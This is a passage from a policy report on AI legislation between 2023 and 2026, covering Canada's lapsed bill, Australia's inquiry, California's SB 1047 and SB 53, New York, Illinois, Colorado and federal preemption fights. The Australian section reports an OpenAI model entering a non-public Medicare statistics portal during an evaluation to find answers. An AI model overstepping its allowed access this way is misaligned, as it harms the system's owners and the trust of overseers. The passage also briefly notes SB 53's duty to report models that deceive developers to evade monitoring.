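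The industry committee of Canada's House of Commons began hearing witnesses on the government's AI bill in September 2023. That autumn François-Philippe Champagne, the minister responsible, proposed long amendments that listed classes of high-impact systems and added duties for general-purpose ones, so witnesses had to comment on a text that was still changing. Several academics complained that the government had not consulted the public before introducing the bill. They also objected that the new AI commissioner would answer to the minister whose department promoted the industry. In February 2024 representatives of large technology companies told the committee that the bill did not distinguish high-risk systems clearly enough from the rest.

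Bengio testified the same month and asked the committee to pass the law quickly, as he had asked the US Senate to act the previous July. Members began voting on amendments in April, but stalled on the privacy clauses and never reached the AI part.

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and Parliament was prorogued, which ended the session. Bills that have not passed by then die, including the AI act. An election followed in April. The act had been before Parliament for two and a half years, longer than a bill in Congress can last. Its critics had wanted it rewritten, but it died because of a crisis in the governing party, without a vote on its merits.

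The government has since split its plans into narrower bills. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, would require the companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly", including by reducing harmful content and having a plan for users at risk of suicide or violence. It would also keep children under 16 off social media, according to CityNews' *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (2026). Bill C-36, introduced five days later, would require companies to be open about automated decisions that significantly affect people. Its largest fines would be $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue.

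Evan Solomon, the AI minister, noted that the existing privacy law is 25 years old and predates the iPhone. This is the government's third attempt to replace it. According to CityNews' *Ottawa’s new surveillance pricing rules not likely to take effect before 2028* (2026), officials expect the new regulator to take about 18 months to set up once the law passes, so planned rules on using personal data to set individual prices are unlikely to apply before 2028. In Narcity's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded an AI safety group in Canada, called C-34 an "important first step" whose value would depend on the regulations. As reported in June, the duties concern what chatbots do to their users and do not address the loss of control that worried Bengio.

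### Australia: testimony after a breach

Australia's Senate set up a committee on AI in March 2024. In its final report that November, the committee recommended a dedicated law on high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The Senate expects a government reply within three months, but the government did not table its reply until 1 April 2026, sixteen months later and after an election. In March 2025 another committee, which audits public spending, had warned that AI could soon outpace the government's ability to manage it. It recommended a permanent parliamentary committee on AI, according to its release on Medianet (2025).

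Australia's Parliament created a temporary joint committee on AI in August 2026. The opposition said the committee was its idea and the government had backed it (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*). The public did not yet know that an OpenAI model had broken into Australian government websites.

On 18 June, the model entered a non-public portal with statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, while looking for answers during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. OpenAI said the model had not obtained any personal health records.

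On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before the committee in Sydney. Altman had declined to come. Kwon opened with an apology and said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. Its staff had also treated the breach as a matter for technical contacts. He agreed that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jo Briskey, the committee's chair, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

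Altman had mostly given the Senate forecasts in 2023, but Kwon testified about a breach that had already happened, and Australian officials could compare his account with their own records. His most useful admission was that the government depended on OpenAI to learn of the breach. OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents, and Kwon said it would welcome a law that made reporting mandatory. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and found none, but the committee could not check this independently.

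The government moved much faster than it had after the 2024 report. The committee sent early recommendations to the prime minister on 12 October, and on 10 November the government promised a law and a new regulator for frontier AI companies. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish their safety plans, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The announcement did not include a draft bill or define which companies the law would cover.

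The government promised a law five weeks after the hearing, but the breach probably did more than the testimony to bring that about. The government had already ordered its own review, and had planned to introduce legislation on frontier models by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

The committee's influence may show more in the details. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), its final report makes 46 recommendations, including that evaluators have "employee-like access" inside AI companies. It also recommends that regulators not use a company's mandatory incident disclosures to punish it, although they could still investigate independently. The aim is to encourage companies to report early, which OpenAI had failed to do. The report also repeats the audit committee's call,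 made twenty months earlier, for a permanent committee on AI.

### Who proposes, who replies and what survives an election

| Legislature | Who proposes most successful laws | Must the government reply to a committee? | What an election does to unfinished bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Members | No | They lapse |
| European Union | The Commission | It must give reasons for refusing a formal request from the Parliament for a law | The new Parliament can continue work on them |
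| United Kingdom | Ministers | By convention, normally within two months | They lapse |
| Canada | Ministers | Within 120 days, if a House of Commons committee asks | They lapse |
| Australia | Ministers | The Senate expects a reply within three months | They lapse |

In the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, ministers usually command a majority in the lower house and decide what it debates. A committee that persuades them has overcome most of the obstacles that stopped the US bills, but it has few other options if they refuse, as British committees have found since 2023. This control helps explain how Australia's government could promise a law so quickly and how Britain's could delay one for more than two years.

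A duty to reply does little to change this. The British convention requires ministers only to state a position, and Australian ministers have failed to do so on time despite theirs. The duty does make it harder for a government to ignore a warning silently, whereas no one in Congress had to explain why the licensing plan had stalled.

The rule on elections gives the EU an advantage on slow, technical laws. Its legislators still tried to finish the AI Act before the Parliament's election in June 2024, since new members might have wanted to reopen the deal. But if they had missed that deadline, they would not have lost three years of work the way Canada lost its earlier bill when a session ended. Canada's two bills of 2026 face the same risk. Australia's next federal election is due in 2028, so a bill introduced on the government's timetable would have at least a year to pass.

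## 2024 to 2026: state legislatures pass their own AI laws

In September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley published their federal framework, which never reached a committee vote. The same month, Scott Wiener, a Democrat in California's state senate, published an outline of an AI bill and asked for comments. Both chambers of the legislature passed the full bill within a year, but the governor vetoed it.

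California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on frontier models. Three features of state government may explain why they acted before Congress. Many state legislatures sit for only a few months a year, so members have to decide quickly. One party often controls both chambers and the governor's office. A bill usually needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate.

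Committees also work differently in California. They usually hear a few witnesses on a bill and vote on it the same day, so the hearing and the markup are in effect one event.

### California's SB 1047

Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order. He said that, as far as he knew, no such model existed yet.

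Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have set standards for the audits.

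If a model caused harm or an imminent danger to the public, the state could have fined its developer up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat offence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

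The bill therefore included most of what Altman had asked the US Senate for, but not a licensing requirement. Wiener told an Assembly committee that some AI workers had pressed him to add one and that he "politely said no". He also refused to let private citizens sue under the bill or to make developers pay for harm they had taken reasonable care to prevent.

### Who testified in Sacramento

The state senate's judiciary committee heard the bill on 2 April 2024. Its chair, Thomas Umberg, said he had received only two letters against it but "a bazillion phone calls", according to CalMatters (2024), which publishes transcripts of state hearings. An opponent argued that the bill favoured large companies because it exempted models adapted from existing ones and put the burden on newcomers building their own. Wiener replied that this argument tended to come from the big companies. Umberg wanted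 clearer definitions and doubted that a threshold chosen in 2024 would last, but his committee approved the bill 8 to 0.

At the next major hearing, on 18 June, each side had two witnesses with two minutes each, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The supporters were Sneha Revanur, the 19-year-old founder of Encode Justice, and Ari Kagan, who had founded an AI start-up. One opponent, from a small San Diego weather-forecasting company that the bill did not cover, feared that limits on large models would hurt the small firms that build on them, and that someone could use a forecast of dry weather to plan a wildfire. The other, Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to holding developers liable for misuse by others.

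Several technology trade groups then registered their opposition, but no company that builds frontier models spoke. The committee got its best information on costs from Chris Painter of METR, which took no position on the bill. He said that testing for the dangers described in the bill took less than ten weeks and cost between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. He estimated that this was a single-digit percentage of the cost of a $100 million training run. His figures applied to the models of 2024, but they were hard to reconcile with Daylami's claim that the requirements were unworkable.

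Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin asked what harm there would be in waiting. In reply, Wiener pointed to social media, as Blumenthal had in Washington, and to data privacy. He also said that AI companies had told Congress and the White House they would test their models, and had signed similar promises in Seoul a few weeks earlier.

### Did the companies keep to what they had told the Senate?

Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill and support federal regulation (OpenAI, 2024). He argued that only a "clear federal framework" would preserve the US lead over China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. The company also warned that developers would leave California, Fortune (2024) reported. But the bill applied to anyone doing business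 in the state, so moving engineers elsewhere would not have avoided it.

OpenAI had not formally reversed itself, because Altman had asked for a national agency, not state laws. But in June, Wiener had told the Assembly committee that the majority leader of the US House expected no significant AI legislation to advance in Congress. Waiting for a federal law therefore meant going without the tests and audits Altman had called for.

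Anthropic's positions stayed closer to Amodei's testimony. The company suggested amendments to SB 1047, and Wiener adopted changes that Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* criticised for weakening the bill. In 2025 Anthropic supported Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which several trade groups opposed.

### Newsom's veto

The state senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, described an intense lobbying campaign against the bill by the technology industry.

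Newsom gave three main reasons. First, a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Second, the bill set strict standards whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. Third, he wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

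He wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's first two reasons are hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and places its heaviest duties only on companies with large revenues. Its requirements depend no more than SB 1047's did on how customers use a model. Of his three complaints, only the lack of evidence led to new work.

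### The expert report and SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to study how the state should regulate frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also recommended outside evaluation, protection for whistleblowers and thresholds that the state could revise. The report cited tobacco companies, which hid their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a reason to make developers disclose what they know.

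Before the report came out, Wiener had already introduced SB 53. He did so on 7 January 2025, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. That vote is weak evidence of support for the final law, because the Assembly added the main safety duties afterwards. The Senate passed the amended bill 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

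The Assembly's privacy committee had also added mandatory third-party audits in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025). Wiener's amendments of 5 September, a week before the Assembly's final vote, removed the audits to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the annual revenue threshold for the strictest requirements from $100 million to $500 million.

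| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Large companies publish their own plan and must follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk was unreasonable | No ban |
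| Full shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Independent audits | Required | Dropped |
| Serious incidents | Report to the state | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, but not contractors |
| Oversight | New state board | Attorney General and emergency services office |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of training computation; 30 percent for repeats | $1 million per violation |

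Both versions also included plans for a public computing cluster for researchers. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The governor's office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), justified the law partly by "the failure of the federal government" to enact a comprehensive AI policy.

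Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, said that companies "will be defining their own safety protocols" under the bill and would then have to follow them. A cautious company could therefore take on stricter obligations than a careless one. The state can punish a large developer for breaking its published plan or misleading the public about it, but not for writing a weak plan. The maximum fine for one violation amounts to at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

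The duty to report incidents is also narrow. If someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it, the company normally has to report this only if it caused death or injury. The company must also report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of the Australian health insurance portal injured nobody, so the law would probably not have required a report if it had happened in California.

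The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) reported that the state's Justice Department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for enforcement. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final law sends to the emergency services office instead. A disclosure law needs fewer experts than the licensing body that Blumenthal wanted, but the state still needs staff who can understand the disclosures.

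### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to California's law.

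Legislators wrote those changes into an amending bill, S.8828, in 2026. The act now applies to companies with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

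### Illinois requires audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but that many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as closely following the definitions and thresholds used in California and New York. The act requires companies to offer employees ways to report dangers internally, and it stops cities and counties from writing their own AI rules.

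The act includes the audit requirement that California had dropped. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, more than four and a half years after Altman asked the US Senate for independent audits.

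Dougherty (2026) reported that Illinois legislators estimate the three states account for about 40 percent of the US market for AI. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls their laws "essentially a national framework". That is largely right for published documents, since a safety plan posted online for California is available everywhere. But each state enforces its own law, and none of the laws requires approval before a model is released.

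### Who checks the auditors

An audit is useful only if the auditor is competent and independent. At a panel in December 2026, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia said his state was considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors, Keith reported. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wanted legislators to first define what an audit would measure.

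Two California bills under consideration in September 2026 concerned AI certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a legal defence against some lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405, which Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct.

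As introduced, neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 required developers to undergo an audit. SB 813 offered companies a reward for accepting outside scrutiny, but they could have looked for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have worked well alongside a mandatory audit like Illinois's, although registration alone does not show that an auditor knows how to test a frontier model.

### Colorado replaces its own law

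Colorado legislators passed SB 24-205 in May 2024, about a month after its introduction. The law covered "high-risk" AI systems that companies use in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, regardless of the underlying model. It required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Each violation could cost up to $20,000 under the state's consumer protection law.

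Governor Jared Polis signed the act despite his concerns and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect, according to the National Law Review (2026). They could not agree on a revision in their 2025 regular session. They postponed the effective date from February to 30 June 2026 in a special session that August.

Musk's company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, as did the US Justice Department, which was under a presidential order to contest state AI laws. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), without deciding whether the act was lawful. Colorado's Attorney General, Phillip Weiser, said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026).

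Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the 2024 act was due to take effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Companies must tell people about the tools, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights. The law drops the 2024 act's general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). According to Holland & Knight (2026), it also makes allowances for health care providers, insurers and lenders that already follow federal rules, and it voids contracts that would make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination.

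The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the rewrite of Colorado's 2024 AI law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Robert Rodriguez, the senate majority leader and a sponsor of the new law, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead" of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

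The lawsuits probably affected the timing of the change more than its direction, since Polis had wanted a weaker law from the start. The replacement omits the original's central duty and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, more than two and a half years after the original passed, unless xAI's case delays it. The EU also postponed its high-risk rules but kept most of their substance.

### How few state laws concern frontier models

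CCIA counted 131 AI laws of all kinds in 2025, from 1,134 bills. According to Broadband Breakfast, the count dates from November, before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. SB 53 was therefore the only one of the 131 that set comprehensive safety rules for frontier models.

Most state AI laws concern particular uses. In August 2026, for example, Newsom signed one on AI and the State Bar, which regulates California's lawyers. Some are much broader, such as Connecticut's SB 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026 although CCIA had asked him to veto it. Only three states have comprehensive laws on frontier models, the most powerful ones, and all three laws follow a similar design, so a large total of state AI laws can make regulation of these models look more widespread and varied than it is.

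### Do the usual explanations hold?

The table gives the dates against which to check the three explanations for the states' speed.

| Bill | Introduction to signature or veto | Signature to effect |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | About 5 weeks | Never took effect |
| California SB 1047 | Nearly 8 months, then vetoed | None |
| California SB 53 | Nearly 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | About 9 months | About 12 months |
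| Colorado SB 26-189 | At most 4 months | 7½ months |
| Illinois SB 315 | At most 18 months; 45 days after the Senate passed it | 6 months; audits after 18 months |

Short sessions best explain the speed of Colorado, whose legislature meets for 120 days a year. It passed its AI law in a month, and the rush left legislators trying to repair it for the next two years. California's session lasts two years, as long as a Congress, but a bill must normally leave its first chamber by about the start of June. The state senate passed SB 1047 on 21 May 2024 and SB 53 on 28 May 2025. Congress has no comparable mid-session deadline, and that difference may matter more than session length.

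Single-party control is a weaker explanation. Democrats controlled both chambers and the governor's office in all four states, but SB 1047 still did not become law. Republicans control Utah's government, but Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew his frontier bill in 2026. Republicans also held the presidency and both chambers of Congress from January 2025 but had not passed a comprehensive AI law by December 2026.

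The 60-vote rule does not explain these results either, because all three bills would have cleared a 60 percent threshold. SB 1047 won 32 votes in California's 40-seat senate, and SB 53 won 29 on its final vote. Illinois's senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, according to *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026). Some members may have supported a bill they knew would pass anyway, so the same proposals might have won fewer votes under a filibuster. But state leaders did schedule votes on these bills, whereas the Future of AI Innovation Act never got a vote in the full US Senate.

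Because bills needed the governor's signature, opponents could also focus on persuading one person. California's legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it did not try, and it had not overridden any governor in more than four decades. Newsom, Hochul and Polis all ended up with weaker laws than the bills their legislatures had first sent them.

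## 2025 to 2026: attempts in Washington to override state AI laws

As states wrote AI laws, opponents asked the federal government to stop them. Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, President Trump issued an executive order against them, and two House members from opposite parties drafted a federal bill to replace some of them. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute overriding state AI laws, and California's SB 53 was still in force.

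### The hearings change subject

On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing mainly about how the United States could stay ahead of China. Two years earlier he had asked Blumenthal's Senate subcommittee for an agency to license the most capable models. Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, asked him how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a heavy-handed system of government approval before release. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

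A licence is a form of advance approval, so this answer is hard to reconcile with his 2023 request for licensing. Cruz's question was loaded and wrong about the EU's AI Act, which does not require companies to get permission before releasing a general-purpose model. But Altman could have said that he still wanted licences for the most dangerous systems, and he did not. He told the committee that self-regulation was not enough, but that he had become more afraid of rules that went too far. He also doubted that OpenAI could comply with 50 different sets of state rules, and wanted a single light-touch federal framework. The national rules he had asked for in 2023 were much stricter.

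Two weeks later a House subcommittee took up state AI regulation directly. Its staff had counted more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first four months of 2025. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that "excessive state and local mandates" and European regulation were squeezing American companies from both sides. He asked Congress for a "learning period moratorium", a fixed-term ban on state AI regulation.

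Thierer testified again in September 2025, when a House Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on whether federal law should displace state AI laws. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), he said Congress could ban state AI rules in general, or only certain kinds, such as rules on frontier models or algorithmic bias. He said it could also set up a federal working group to coordinate with the states. Democrats on the panel wanted to keep state safeguards and the common law, the judge-made rules under which injured people usually sue. Darrell Issa, the Republican chair, called the session "perhaps the last" before a markup.

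Some members of Congress still raised the warnings of 2023. That same month, Blumenthal and Hawley questioned witnesses about chatbots that harm children, and Blumenthal again called for AI systems to be tested before release. But the House members at Issa's hearing were debating whether the federal government or the states should regulate AI companies, a question that had barely come up when Altman first testified.

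### The ten-year moratorium

House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the 2025 budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decisions, and it included no federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

The budget bill was attractive because the Senate could pass it by a simple majority, under a procedure called reconciliation, so the moratorium would not need 60 votes. Everything in a reconciliation bill has to affect federal spending or revenue, so Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter version with him and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

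eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the defeat to state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin exaggerates the support for state laws, though. Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, and many senators who disliked a ban with nothing behind it might accept one that came with federal rules.

In November 2025 Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws hoped to include it in the annual defence act. A group of members of Congress objected in a letter to the leaders of both chambers dated 26 November (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). The defence act that Trump signed three weeks later contained no moratorium.

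### Executive Order 14365

By then Trump had acted alone. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme after they had paid to build networks.

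Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called the order "exactly the opposite of what our country needs right now". He argued that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

### What can displace a state law

The US Constitution makes federal law, meaning the Constitution itself, treaties and statutes passed by Congress, supreme over state law. A federal agency's rule can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make it. The president can use an executive order to direct how executive branch officials use their existing powers, but not to cancel a state law.

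Congress can expressly preempt state law in a statute and choose how much of it to displace. If a federal statute does not mention state law, a court may still find state law preempted because the two conflict, which lawyers call conflict preemption.

One way to show that federal law overrides a state law is to prove that nobody could obey both. This is difficult, and Florida avocado growers failed to do it in a 1963 Supreme Court case. Federal rules judged the maturity of their fruit by picking date, size and weight, while California required a minimum oil content. The Court held that federal law did not override California's rule, because growers could satisfy both by leaving the fruit on the tree longer.

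The other way is to show that the state law is an obstacle to the aims of Congress or an agency. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit claiming that Honda should have fitted an airbag in a 1987 car. Honda could have fitted one without breaking any federal rule. But the Transportation Department, acting under a statute, had deliberately given manufacturers a choice of safety devices, and a state duty to install airbags would have taken that choice away. Whether a stricter state law survives can therefore depend on whether the federal rule was meant as a minimum or as a considered balance.

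Trump's task force can only bring such arguments to a judge. It can also argue that a state law unconstitutionally interferes with interstate commerce, which requires no federal statute. In either case the judge decides, and the order does not strengthen the argument. The funding condition puts pressure on states, but a state that accepts the loss of the money keeps its law. Butler is therefore right that the order cannot eliminate state laws, though it may make them expensive to keep.

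### The White House framework and the FTC's theory

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It changed no law. Matt Schruers of CCIA said the framework underlined the urgency of American leadership in AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

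The administration also tried to use an existing federal law to override state AI laws. Trump's order had asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts them, on the theory that a state might force a company to alter truthful output and so deceive its users. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

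EPIC replied that the FTC "does not have the authority to preempt state law". That is too broad, because an agency can displace state law with a valid rule if Congress has given it that power. The objection is much stronger against a policy statement, which gives an agency's reading of a statute without making a rule, and which a court could find persuasive or ignore. The commission would also have to show an actual conflict between state and federal law, and a company can usually take care not to discriminate without lying to anyone.

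Colorado replaced its act before any court ruled on whether it was lawful, and no court had ruled on the FTC's theory either by the end of November 2026.

### Utah's HB 286

The White House could influence Utah without legal power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former technology sales manager at Google, had written a bill covering developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue of at least $500 million would have had to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use their chatbots and the chatbots had a million monthly users. The bill would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

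On 12 February 2026 a White House office wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican leader of Utah's Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes the letter, relying on a report in The Next Web. A Utah House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it, which may be another description of the same outcome.

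The letter probably helped defeat the bill, since state senators seldom get one from a president of their own party about a single bill. But the only public evidence is that the bill failed after the letter, and bills fail in state senates for many reasons. Republican voters still backed Fiefia after the quarrel. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the party's primary, 69.5 percent to 30.5. He intends to bring the bill back in 2027.

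### The draft of June 2026

The administration's view of AI was also changing. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, writes that officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI before Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April 2026. In early June, Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to voluntarily let the government review their frontier models for 30 days before release.

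Days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They wanted more uniform AI rules and argued that a lasting policy had to be "written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day.

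In return, the draft bill would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* quotes this clause and its exception for state laws on what happens after a company deploys a model.

It was hard to tell how the draft would treat individual state laws. Trahan's office said it would preempt a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft made no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

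On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The lawmakers, including Fiefia, warned in a letter that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They were worried about laws that might or might not fall under the clause. For example, a company could argue that a privacy law limiting what data it can train on regulates AI development, and the state would have to defend the law in court even if it eventually won.

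In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock judged the draft the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but still "net-negative" because it displaced so much state law. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also objected, calling preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The FRONTIER Act

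Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. The Speaker sent it to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Under the bill's text, a developer's duties would grow with its size (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
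| Large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

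The count of 10²⁶ operations includes later fine-tuning as well as training. A new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise this threshold but not lower it. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computation, as Altman had suggested in 2023, the official could not bring those models under the law.

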